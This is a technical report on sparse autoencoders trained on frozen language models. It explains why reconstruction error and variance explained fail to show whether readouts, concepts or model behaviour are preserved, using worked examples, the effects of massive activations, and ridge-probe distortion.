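# Faithfulness and interpretability as competing goals for sparse autoencoders on frozen models

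## What a sparse autoencoder does to a frozen model, and three things its user may want

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, most often a language model. It rewrites each internal state as a short list of active features, then approximately rebuilds the state from that list. The raw states are hard to interpret, but many of the learned features have a meaning people can name, such as a language, a topic or a grammatical tense. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEs trained on three sizes of the Qwen3 language model, following earlier public collections for the Gemma and Llama families. The SAEs for the smallest model had dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features, of which 80 or 160 were meant to be active at a time.

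The rebuilt state almost never matches the original exactly. How much that matters depends on what the SAE is for. Someone who only wants to know whether a piece of information is still present can tolerate losses that would make the SAE useless to someone who needs the model to behave as it did before.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it holds a vector of numbers for every token, called the activation. In GPT-2 small, an old and modest OpenAI model still used in much SAE research, this vector has 768 numbers. Many SAEs work on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information.

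Individual neurons, meaning the single numbers in a model's hidden layers, are hard to interpret because the same neuron often responds to several unrelated things, a property that researchers call polysemanticity. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this happens because a network can represent more features than it has dimensions if it gives each feature a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions that are all at right angles to each other, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active feature looks like slight activity in others. This interference does little harm when each feature is rarely active, because features are then rarely active at the same time.

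"Toy Models of Superposition" showed this in a very small network that had to store five features, of varying importance, in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

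It is still a hypothesis that large language models do the same. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons for every feature, and that methods like the SAE can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Still, if the hypothesis is right and an activation is roughly a sum of a few directions from a large set, one can try to learn that set.

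### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Write $x$ for an activation with $d$ numbers. The SAE's encoder turns it into a code $z$ with $m$ numbers, where $m$ is usually much larger than $d$, and the decoder turns the code back into a reconstruction $\hat{x}$:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets many entries of the code to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction in activation space, and a feature is one coordinate of the code together with its direction (some papers say "latent"). Training minimises a loss with two parts:

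$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\,\|z\|_1.$$

The first part is the reconstruction error, which is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. Papers often divide this error by the total size or variance of the activations. The second part is the sparsity penalty, weighted by $\lambda$.

The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active per input. It makes a poor training penalty, because a count does not change when a feature's value moves slightly, so gradient descent gets no signal from it. There are three common ways round this:

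- ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative entries to zero and charges for the summed size of the rest, as in the loss above.
- TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, applied to language models as large as GPT-4, keeps the $k$ largest entries of each code, zeroes the others and needs no penalty.
- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the $kB$ largest entries across a batch of $B$ activations, so that the average stays at $k$ while single inputs get more or fewer.

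The L1 version now serves mainly as a baseline. One reason is that L1 penalises the size of active features as well as their number, and so pulls them all towards zero. Halving every code entry and doubling the length of every decoder direction would also halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so SAE training usually fixes the length of the decoder directions at one.

### One activation, four features

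Suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, and its SAE has four features in two opposite pairs. The first pair is French text and computer code, and the second is past and future tense. The activation is $x = (2.0, -0.5)$, which is clearly French and mildly future. The encoder measures how far $x$ points along each feature's direction. The ReLU version then subtracts 0.1 through its bias and sets negative values to zero, while the TopK version has no bias and keeps only the largest entry.

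| Feature | Direction | Match with $x$ | Code, ReLU with L1 | Code, TopK with $k=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. French text | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 2. Computer code | (−1, 0) | −2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Past tense | (0, 1) | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. Future tense | (0, −1) | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Reconstruction | | | (1.9, −0.4) | (2.0, 0) |
| Squared error | | | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| Active features | | | 2 | 1 |

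The sparsity penalty causes the 0.1 shortfall in the ReLU column. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the code (1.9, 0, 0, 0.4) has a loss of 0.02 + 0.2 × 2.3 = 0.48, while the code that rebuilds $x$ exactly, (2.0, 0, 0, 0.5), has a loss of 0.50. Training therefore settles on the first code. TopK gets the French feature exactly right but drops the tense feature, losing about 6% of the activation's squared length.

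If the same batch also contains a second activation, (0.3, 0.1), TopK with $k=1$ keeps one feature for each, for a total squared error of 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.26. BatchTopK also keeps two features in total, but it can keep both for the first activation and none for the second. It then reconstructs the first perfectly, and the total error is 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10. After training there may be no batch to select from, so a fixed threshold is used instead, as *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes for its own BatchTopK models. In this example, any threshold between 0.3 and 0.5 would keep the same features.

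### What "frozen" implies

A frozen model is a trained network whose weights stay fixed during study. Its later layers were trained on the original activations. If they receive an approximation instead, they process it with the same weights, however poorly those weights suit it.

Suppose a neuron in the next layer of the made-up model switches on when the second number of the activation falls below −0.45. The neuron is on for the original activation, where that number is −0.5, but off for the ReLU reconstruction, where it is −0.4. The ReLU reconstruction still contains the information about tense. A neuron trained afresh on such reconstructions would set its threshold at −0.35 and switch on in all the same cases as the old one did on the originals, but the frozen neuron's threshold can't change. With the TopK reconstruction, even a newly trained neuron couldn't recover the tense, because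 the second number is 0, just as it would be if there were no tense at all.

To measure how the reconstruction affects a real model, researchers use splicing, which means replacing the activation with its reconstruction at one layer and running the rest of the frozen model on it. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) defines this for a network with layer functions $f^{(k)}$. The reconstruction $\hat{a}^{(l)}$ replaces $a^{(l)}$, every later layer runs as usual on its new input, and the model outputs a changed probability distribution over the next token.

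There are two standard ways of comparing that distribution with the original one. Output KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $p(v)$ is the probability that the original model gives to token $v$, and $q(v)$ the probability after splicing. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The cross-entropy increase uses the text itself. A language model's cross-entropy loss is the average of $-\log$ of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the increase is how much this loss rises after splicing.

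Next-token loss can improve even when output KL shows that the spliced model's predictions have moved away from the original's. Suppose the original model gives three tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the spliced model gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The output KL is about 0.027. If the second token comes next, the loss is 1.61 for the original model and 1.20 for the spliced one. Output KL is the more direct measure for a user who wants to preserve the original model's behaviour, including its errors.

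GPT-2 small had a cross-entropy loss of 3.139 on the text that Braun and colleagues used. Splicing in a conventionally trained SAE, with 69.4 features active on average, raised the loss by 0.145. Such an increase is hard to judge on its own, and how large it seems depends heavily on what it is compared with. When Gao and colleagues spliced an SAE with 16 million features into GPT-4, it recovered 98.2% of the model's performance, measured against the loss that results from setting the activations to zero. Zeroing the residual stream does so much damage, however, that even a poor reconstruction scores well on this measure. The spliced model's loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

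### Linear probes

Splicing tests what the frozen model does with a reconstruction. To test what the reconstruction still contains, researchers use a linear probe, a simple predictor that takes a weighted sum of the activation's entries and adds a constant. They fit the weights on labelled examples, such as sentences marked as positive or negative in sentiment. If the probe then predicts the labels well on new examples, a single weighted sum is enough to recover the labelled variable. This does not mean that the model uses the variable. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) insist on this distinction in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, their survey of 138 SAE studies.

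The timing of the fitting matters a good deal. A probe fitted to the original activations and then kept fixed can't adapt to distortion in the reconstructions, just as the frozen neuron couldn't move its threshold from −0.45. A probe fitted to the reconstructions, which this report calls a *refitted readout*, can adapt to a consistent distortion, as the fresh neuron did. A sparse probe works on the SAE's code instead of the reconstruction and can use only a few of the code's features.

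### Three goals

*Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (Deshpande, 2026) treats three things a user may want from an SAE as "separate empirical properties", each with its own test.

**Readout preservation** means that a linear probe refitted on the reconstructions can still predict the variables that a probe could predict from the original activations. For example, a user may want a new probe trained on the reconstructions to still detect whether the text is French. The goal is only definite once someone has named a family of target variables. For those targets, the aim is low readout distortion, meaning that the refitted probe's predictions stay close to those of the probe fitted on the original activations.

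**Concept recovery** means that one feature, or a handful, captures a concept for which the user has labels. For example, the user may want to know which feature represents French and whether it is reliable. Concept recovery concerns the code, and it can fail even when the reconstruction is excellent. Forty features might each capture a little of the concept, or the French feature might not activate on some French words because more specific features activate instead.

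**Behaviour preservation** means that the frozen model gives the same outputs when it runs on the reconstruction as when it runs on its original activations. The usual test is the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the reconstruction spliced in, measured on ordinary text. Another test is the model's accuracy on a particular task with the reconstruction spliced in.

The ReLU version of the made-up SAE meets two of the user's three possible goals. Its features are clean by construction, and a new threshold recovers the tense, but the neuron in the frozen model flips.

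### What "faithfulness" means

People often describe a good SAE as both faithful and interpretable, but "faithful" has too many meanings to be useful without a definition. *DLM-Scope* (2026), a study of SAEs on diffusion language models, aims for a "faithful reparameterization" of the activations and measures it by explained variance, which is high when reconstruction error is low. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, use faithfulness to mean how well the spliced model predicts, regardless of what the features mean. Braun and colleagues write of faithfulness to the original activations at later layers. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a widely used set of SAE tests, use the word in one place for representing the network's internal state and in another for preserving its behaviour.

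Some authors use "faithfulness" to describe explanations instead of reconstructions. Lamsiyah and colleagues call an explanation mechanistically faithful if it identifies computations that the original model uses. Barez and colleagues use "attribution faithfulness" to mean agreement between the importance a method assigns to a component and the effect of intervening on that component.

From here on, "faithfulness" refers only to readout preservation and behaviour preservation. "Interpretability" means concept recovery, which is narrower than common usage. Karvonen and colleagues, for example, use the word only for how well a language model can describe a feature and then predict where it will be active. An SAE can do well on one faithfulness goal and badly on the other, so any claim that an SAE is faithful has to name the goal. A low reconstruction error does not count as meeting either goal.

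## Why a low reconstruction error does not show which goal was met

Researchers usually report reconstruction error as *variance explained*. They first compute the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which compares the SAE's error with the error of always guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}, \qquad \text{variance explained} = 1 - \text{FVU}.$$

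Squared length adds up across perpendicular directions, so the FVU splits into one term per direction:

$$\text{FVU} = \sum_i w_i\,\text{FVU}_i.$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of the total variance that lies along direction $i$, and $\text{FVU}_i$ is the fraction of that variance the reconstruction misses. Each direction therefore counts in proportion to how much the activations vary along it. The formula does not include the model's later layers or any labelled concepts.

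In the made-up model with one number for language and one for tense, suppose the language number has a variance of 4 and the tense number a variance of 0.04. A reconstruction that keeps the language number exactly but replaces the tense number with its average loses all information about tense, yet it misses only 0.04 of the total variance of 4.04, so it explains 99%. A reconstruction that keeps the tense number exactly and misses 1% of the variance in language also explains 99%.

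### Massive activations and the dominance factor

Real language models can be more lopsided than this. At a few tokens, often including the first in a text, a few of the activation's numbers are far larger than usual. These *massive activations* come from early layers and help create attention sinks, which are tokens that later layers attend to heavily whatever the tokens mean. Massive activations can put nearly all the variance along one direction, the first principal component.

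Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the consequences in ten models, from Pythia-70M to Llama-3.1-70B. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at a middle layer, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text. Each SAE had four times as many features as the activation had dimensions, with at most 64 active at once. The first principal component accounted for about 70% of the variance in Gemma-2-9B and 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

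Write $w_1$ for that component's share. The sum above then has two parts:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_1 + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

The SAEs reproduced the first component almost perfectly, with less than 0.3% of their total error lying along it. Setting $\text{FVU}_1$ to zero gives what Delisle and Tan call the dominance factor:

$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}}{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w_1}.$$

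In GPT-2, $w_1$ is about 0.97, and the SAE missed 14% of the variance outside the first component. The total FVU is therefore about 0.03 × 0.14 = 0.0042, so the SAE explained about 99.6% of the total variance. The FVU outside the first component was over 30 times the total FVU. In Qwen-2.5-7B, it was about 890 times the total. The SAE there explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside one direction.

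Massive activations can also make reconstruction look worse than it is for most tokens. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) found that its SAEs reconstructed these activations poorly, so it dropped tokens whose activations had a squared length more than 20 times the layer's median. This removed at most 0.9% of tokens, and variance explained changed by less than 0.03 in four of the five models. In the fifth, Qwen3-8B, those tokens accounted for most of the error.

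How much this affects published SAEs depends on how their makers prepared the activations. For the Gemma Scope and Llama Scope collections, Delisle and Tan found that the FVU outside the first component was typically 2–5% higher than the total FVU. It was about twice the total for Gemma Scope 2 and about 99 times the total for Qwen Scope. The Qwen Scope gap nearly vanished when Delisle and Tan removed the most extreme activations, as Qwen Scope's makers had done in training. For one of OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the ratio of FVU outside the first component to total FVU was 10.9 in the model's original activation space and 1.03 after the rescaling that OpenAI applies to each token. A figure for variance explained therefore means little unless it is reported with the preprocessing used and the tokens included.

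### Important features that do not recur

The dominant direction also distorts judgements about which features matter. A common way to measure a feature's importance is to set it to zero in the reconstruction and see how much the spliced model's loss rises. Delisle and Tan ranked features this way, then looked for each top feature in SAEs trained on the same data from a different random seed. They counted a feature as shared if its cosine similarity with some feature in the other SAE was at least 0.7.

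In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen-2.5-7B, the most important features were less likely to recur in another run than features picked at random. On average, 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 had no match, compared with the 19 to 27 expected for 50 random features.

The reason is that a TopK SAE can build a single direction in infinitely many ways. Suppose an activation is $a v$, where $v$ has length one and points along the first component. One feature pointing along $v$, with an activation of $a$, reproduces it. So do two features that point mostly sideways:

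$$d_{\pm} \approx 0.2\,v \pm 0.98\,u,$$

each with an activation of $2.5a$. The direction $u$ can be any direction perpendicular to $v$, because the two sideways parts cancel. If another training run settles on a different, perpendicular $u$, its features have a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with the first pair, even though both SAEs reconstruct the activation equally well.

This also explains why such features look important. Removing both features loses only the original signal, for a squared error of $a^2$, but removing just one leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled and raises the squared error to $6.25a^2$. In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and two Pythia models, removing only the part of each top feature that lay outside the first component did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole feature.

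An L1 penalty discourages this arrangement, since the sideways pair needs a total activation of $5a$ where one aligned feature needs only $a$. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty to their TopK SAEs for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while L0 and the error outside the first component changed by less than 1%. In every model tested, 95–100% of the top 50 features recurred in the older ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. The penalty, which many newer SAEs omit, therefore had a benefit that reconstruction scores did not measure.

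Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, seem to have found the opposite. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 with different seeds and compared stable features, which reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, with unstable ones, which reappeared in at most 5%. Removing random stable features lowered variance explained and raised spliced loss far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Much of the disagreement is probably due to the different sampling. The features that jointly build the first component dominate a top-50 list but not a random sample, because they make up only about 1% of a dictionary. Delisle and Tan also found a weak tendency for important features to recur more often across whole dictionaries.

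Gerasimov and colleagues found that individual unstable features do not recur from run to run, but together they span much the same part of activation space each time. Different seeds seem to divide the same region in different ways. This matters little for readout preservation, because a refitted probe can use the information however the SAE divides it. Concept recovery is affected more, because a feature that captures a concept in one run may have no counterpart in the next.

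Features can also keep changing after the reconstruction error stops falling. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, SAEs trained on a small arithmetic model reached their final reconstruction loss by epoch 20, but their features kept becoming more similar across seeds for more than 1,000 epochs.

### Taking the dominant direction out

As a correction, Delisle and Tan propose subtracting the first component from every activation, training the SAE on what is left, and adding the exact component back before splicing. The frozen model still receives the large signal that its attention sinks depend on, but the SAE no longer has to build it out of features. The table shows results for five models, with arrows running from the ordinary SAE to the corrected one.

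| Model | Variance on first component | Variance explained, ordinary SAE | Remaining variance unexplained | Loss increase after splicing | Top 50 features shared across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% → 13.7% | 0.081 → 0.074 | 5.5% → 73% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.14% | 22.7% → 22.3% | 0.108 → 0.097 | 6% → 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 25.5% → 24.3% | 0.089 → 0.086 | 39.5% → 94.5% |
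| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% → 21.8% | 0.115 → 0.065 | 6% → 99.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 21.7% → 21.5% | 0.080 → 0.078 | 92% → 94.5% |

Before the correction, the SAE with the highest variance explained did the most damage when spliced in, and the one with the lowest did the least. Losses are not strictly comparable between models, but variance explained would have been a poor guide to that damage here.

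The correction improves the reconstruction, makes the spliced model behave more like the original, and makes the top features repeatable. Qwen-2.5-7B improves most, with 44% less damage from splicing. On tokens with massive activations, its ordinary SAE used about 63 of its 64 active features on directions partly aligned with the first component. On other tokens it used about 27, compared with fewer than three in GPT-2.

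The corrected SAE gets one extra number per token, the size of the first component. When Delisle and Tan cut the SAE to 63 features to compensate, it kept 99% of the improvement in reconstruction in Qwen-2.5-7B and 68–80% in the three other models they checked. The SAE is also no longer used to explain the part of the activation that this number represents.

There is little to correct where no single direction dominates. The Gemma models barely changed. At the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where the first component holds only 11% of the variance, 96% of the top features already recurred, and the correction didn't raise this figure. Concept recovery, measured as average accuracy over four text-classification tasks with probes limited to 20 features, changed by less than one percentage point in every model.

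Someone who only needs a more reliable ranking can keep the existing SAE and leave features partly aligned with the first component out of the ranking. This removed 0.7–3.9% of the active dictionary, and 77.5–96% of the top 50 features in the new ranking recurred across seeds. In a test on subject–verb agreement, the original top features of Pythia-1.4B never switched the model's preference between "is" and "are" as intended. Features from the new ranking did so in 32% of cases, and features from the corrected SAE did so in 37.5%.

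### What the error consists of

The direction of a reconstruction error can matter as much as its size. In early 2024, researchers found that replacing a GPT-2 activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions much more than replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original activation. These became known as "pathological" SAE errors, and they suggested that SAEs were systematically losing something the model's predictions depended on.

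Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the result but questioned the comparison. The random errors were equally likely to point in any direction, whereas real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim therefore generated pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and used the difference between the two as the direction of the random error. At layer 6, these errors changed the output about as much as the SAE's errors did, though the match was worse at some other layers. Much of the apparent pathology in the SAE's errors came from comparing them with random errors that had unusually little effect.

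*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) also found that reconstructions mostly behave like real activations. The study moved an activation step by step towards a target and recorded where the model's response changed fastest. This was around step 41 when the target was a real activation or its reconstruction, and around step 52 when the target was random. Even so, SAE errors do roughly as much damage as a realistic disturbance of the same size, whereas SAEs trained on output KL can make large errors that hardly affect the output.

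Gao and colleagues found that reconstruction error falls as SAEs grow but seems to level off above zero. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied what this error contains by fitting a linear map from each activation to the SAE's error on it, using Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. The map should have failed if the error were noise, but it explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. This suggests that SAEs largely fail to learn some whole regions of activation space. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

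In middle layers, the part of the error that the linear map couldn't predict stayed roughly constant as the SAEs grew at a fixed L0. New SAEs trained on this part had worse reconstructions and less interpretable features than SAEs trained on the predictable part. But when Engels and colleagues added each part back to the spliced reconstruction, both reduced the damage roughly in proportion to their size. The unpredictable part therefore affects the model's performance, even though SAEs have trouble describing it.

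One of the remedies Engels and colleagues suggested was to give SAEs a small channel that carries dense information without passing it through the features. Delisle and Tan's correction is in effect a one-dimensional channel of this kind, but even the corrected SAEs missed 11–28% of the variance outside the first component. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, still treats the origin of the constant error as unresolved. The error could come from structure that no sparse dictionary for a single layer can capture well, or from imperfect training.

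### When variance explained and the goals come apart

Variance explained can mislead within a single model too. He et al. reported both variance explained and spliced loss for every layer of Qwen3-1.7B. For the residual stream, variance explained was consistently high, but spliced loss was good at the first two layers, clearly worse at layers 2 to 4 (counting from zero), and then gradually improved. He et al. suggest that these early layers mix features more strongly. Massive activations may also contribute, since early layers produce them and they can keep variance explained high even when the other activations are reconstructed poorly. Raising the target L0 from 80 to 160 made little difference to variance explained but generally improved spliced loss.

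An SAE can explain less variance than another and still do better on two of the goals. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs for four layers of Pythia-1.4B, but gave each SAE after the first only the part of the activation that a linear map from the previous selected layer couldn't predict. They then added the predicted part back to the reconstruction. These SAEs explained 78–86% of the variance, against 82–90% for ordinary ones. But they preserved the model's loss better at every sparsity level when all four layers were replaced at once, with each reconstruction computed from the unmodified model's activations. With 40 active features, probes limited to five features were also more accurate on the new SAEs (87.9%, against 84.9% on ordinary ones). When each SAE had to work on activations that earlier replacements had already altered, the new SAEs preserved the loss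 better only with 160 or more active features.

Two SAEs can also explain the same share of variance and preserve the model's behaviour equally well, yet differ in how well they recover concepts. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) changes how the encoder scores features. An ordinary encoder gives higher scores to longer activations, even though Qwen3-8B rescales activations before each layer uses them and so discards most of the information about length. The new encoder scores features mainly by direction. Both kinds of SAE explained 77% of the variance and did equally well when spliced into the model. But the best single feature for a labelled concept reached an average accuracy of 81.3% with the new encoder and 66.7% with the ordinary one. The gap was only 3.4 points on Gemma-2-2B, and the ordinary encoder did better on sentiment, where activation length may carry useful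 information.

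## Preserving readouts that are fitted again after compression

Variance explained doesn't measure how well an SAE preserves readouts. Deshpande therefore compares the predictions of linear probes fitted to the original activations with those of probes refitted to the reconstructions, and trains SAEs to keep the two sets of predictions close. Deshpande calls these decoder-preserving SAEs, where "decoder" means the linear probe, not the half of the SAE that reconstructs the activation.

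### One matrix for every probe

Take $n$ activations with $d$ numbers each and stack them as the rows of a matrix $X$. The variable to predict is a vector $y$ with one label per activation, such as 1 for French text and −1 for anything else. A probe with weights $w$ predicts $Xw$. (The formulas leave out the constant that a probe usually adds, which does no harm if the activations and labels average zero.) Ridge regression picks the weights that minimise

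$$\frac{1}{n}\|Xw-y\|_2^2+\lambda\|w\|_2^2.$$

The first term is the average squared error of the predictions. The second penalizes large weights, with strength $\lambda>0$. Without this penalty, a probe with more weights than examples could fit any labels, including random ones.

The best weights are $M^{-1}X^\top y$, where $M=X^\top X+n\lambda I$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. Multiplying them by $X$ gives the predictions:

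$$\hat{y}=XM^{-1}X^\top y.$$

The $n \times n$ matrix that multiplies $y$ here, $K_X=XM^{-1}X^\top$, is the ridge prediction operator. It turns any list of labels into the predictions of the ridge probe fitted to those labels. It depends only on the activations and the penalty, so the same matrix gives the probe's predictions for any variable.

To see what $K_X$ does, split the activations into perpendicular directions and let $\sigma_i^2$ be their squared size along direction $i$, added up over all $n$ examples. The probe then reproduces this fraction of whatever part of the target lies along that direction:

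$$q_i=\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2+n\lambda}.$$

In the made-up model with one number for language and one for tense, the variances were 4 and 0.04. Over 25 examples in which the two numbers are uncorrelated, their squared deviations sum to 100 and 1. With a penalty of $\lambda=0.04$, so that $n\lambda=1$, probes predict the language number at 99% of its true size but the tense number at only 50%. How strong a signal must be to count as readable therefore depends on the penalty.

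### Distortion for one target and for many

Let $\hat{X}$ hold the reconstructions of the same $n$ activations. The readout distortion of a target $y$ is the squared distance between the two probes' predictions:

$$d(y)=\|K_X\,y-K_{\hat{X}}\,y\|_2^2.$$

The labels affect $d(y)$ only through the probes, so it measures how much the predictions change, not whether they get worse. A reconstruction that made a variable easier to predict would also score above zero.

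A user with many targets in mind needs an average, and for that has to specify how likely each target is. This distribution is the task prior. The average depends on it only through the matrix $\Sigma_y=\mathbb{E}[yy^\top]$, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the average product of the labels of examples $i$ and $j$. The entry is positive if the two examples tend to get similar labels. Writing $\Delta=K_X-K_{\hat{X}}$, the average distortion is

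$$D^2=\mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta y\|_2^2=\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_y\,\Delta^\top\Delta),$$

where $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. Dividing by the average squared size of the original predictions, $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_y K_X^\top K_X)$, gives the relative distortion.

The simplest prior is isotropic, $\Sigma_y=I$, under which every example's label has the same variance and varies independently of the others. $D^2$ is then the sum of the squared entries of $\Delta$. A reconstruction that keeps the language number and loses the tense number explains 99% of the variance, but its relative distortion under this prior is $0.25/(0.98+0.25)$, or about 20%.

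### Refitted and fixed readouts

These formulas apply when the user fits a new probe to the reconstructions. If the user instead keeps an old probe with weights $w$, its predictions change by $(X-\hat{X})w$, the reconstruction error measured along one direction. If $w$ is equally likely to point in any direction, the average squared change is proportional to the ordinary squared error. Squared error is therefore already a sensible loss for a user who will keep old probes but doesn't know which ones.

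Ridge regression limits how far a refitted probe can adapt. Suppose a reconstruction halves every activation in the language-and-tense model. A fixed probe's prediction of language falls from 99% of its true size to 49.5%, while a refitted probe nearly doubles its weight and brings the prediction back to 96%. For tense, the fixed probe's prediction falls from 50% to 25%, but the refitted probe's falls further, to 20%, because the penalty on larger weights outweighs the improvement in fit from such a weak signal. Readout distortion therefore includes changes of scale that an unpenalized probe would undo.

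### Equal error, different readouts

Deshpande uses an example with two activations to prove that squared error and L0 together don't determine which readouts survive. Let $X$ be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so that the activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Set $\lambda=0.5$, which makes $n\lambda=1$. The SAE has two features, one along each axis. Reconstruction A raises the first diagonal entry to 1.5, and reconstruction B raises the second to 1.5.

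For a diagonal entry $t$, the matching entry of the prediction operator is $t^2/(t^2+1)$. This is 0.5 when $t=1$ and $2.25/3.25\approx0.692$ when $t=1.5$. The difference is 0.192, and its square is 0.037.

| | Original | Reconstruction A | Reconstruction B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First activation | (1, 0) | (1.5, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Second activation | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1.5) |
| Squared error | | 0.25 | 0.25 |
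| L0 | | 1 | 1 |
| Predictions for labels (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (0.692, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Predictions for labels (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.692) |
| Distortion for labels (1, 0) | | 0.037 | 0 |
| Distortion for labels (0, 1) | | 0 | 0.037 |

B is the better choice for a user who cares about the first set of labels, and A for one who cares about the second. This holds for every positive penalty, because $t^2/(t^2+n\lambda)$ rises with $t$. In this example the distortion moves the predictions closer to the true label of 1, so it doesn't make them less accurate.

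The isotropic average is 0.037 for both reconstructions, so it can't distinguish them either. To compare two SAEs target by target, Deshpande subtracts one's matrix $\Delta^\top\Delta$ from the other's and calls the result $Q$. The difference in distortion for a target $y$ is then $y^\top Q\,y$. Here $Q$ has 0.037 and −0.037 on its diagonal. These sum to zero, so neither reconstruction is better on average, but their opposite signs mean that each is better for some target. For one SAE to be at least as good as the other for every target, all nonzero eigenvalues of $Q$ must have the same sign, which is much harder to achieve than a better average.

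Squared error still sets a limit on the damage. With the isotropic prior,

$$D^2\le\frac{(\|X\|+\|\hat{X}\|)^2}{(n\lambda)^2}\,\|X-\hat{X}\|_F^2.$$

Here $\|X\|$ is the largest of the $\sigma_i$, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of a matrix. A perfect reconstruction therefore has no readout distortion. But the limit is loose. For reconstruction A it is $2.5^2\times0.25\approx1.56$, about 42 times the true value, and it gets looser as the penalty shrinks.

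### What levelling off changes

A simplified problem shows how the two measures differ. Suppose a reconstruction may keep only $r$ directions but faces no sparsity limit. The squared error from dropping direction $i$ is $\sigma_i^2$. The isotropic readout distortion is

$$q_i^2=\left(\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2+n\lambda}\right)^2.$$

No reconstruction with $r$ directions preserves $K_X$ better than the one that drops the weakest directions of $X$. Any such reconstruction has a prediction operator with at most $r$ directions. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the closest such operator to $K_X$ keeps the $r$ largest values of $q_i$, and its squared error is the sum of the other $q_i^2$. Dropping the weakest directions of $X$ produces exactly this operator.

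Both costs rise with $\sigma_i^2$, so both objectives keep the same directions. What changes is how much each one counts. With $n\lambda=1$:

| Squared size of the direction | Cost under squared error | Cost under readout distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.9998 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.980 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Dropping a direction of squared size 100 adds 100 times as much squared error as dropping one of squared size 1, but only about 3.9 times as much readout distortion. Once a direction is strong enough for a probe to read almost perfectly, making it stronger barely increases the distortion from dropping it. Dropping a single direction can add at most 1 to the readout distortion, which would matter in models like Qwen-2.5-7B, where one direction holds 99.9% of the variance.

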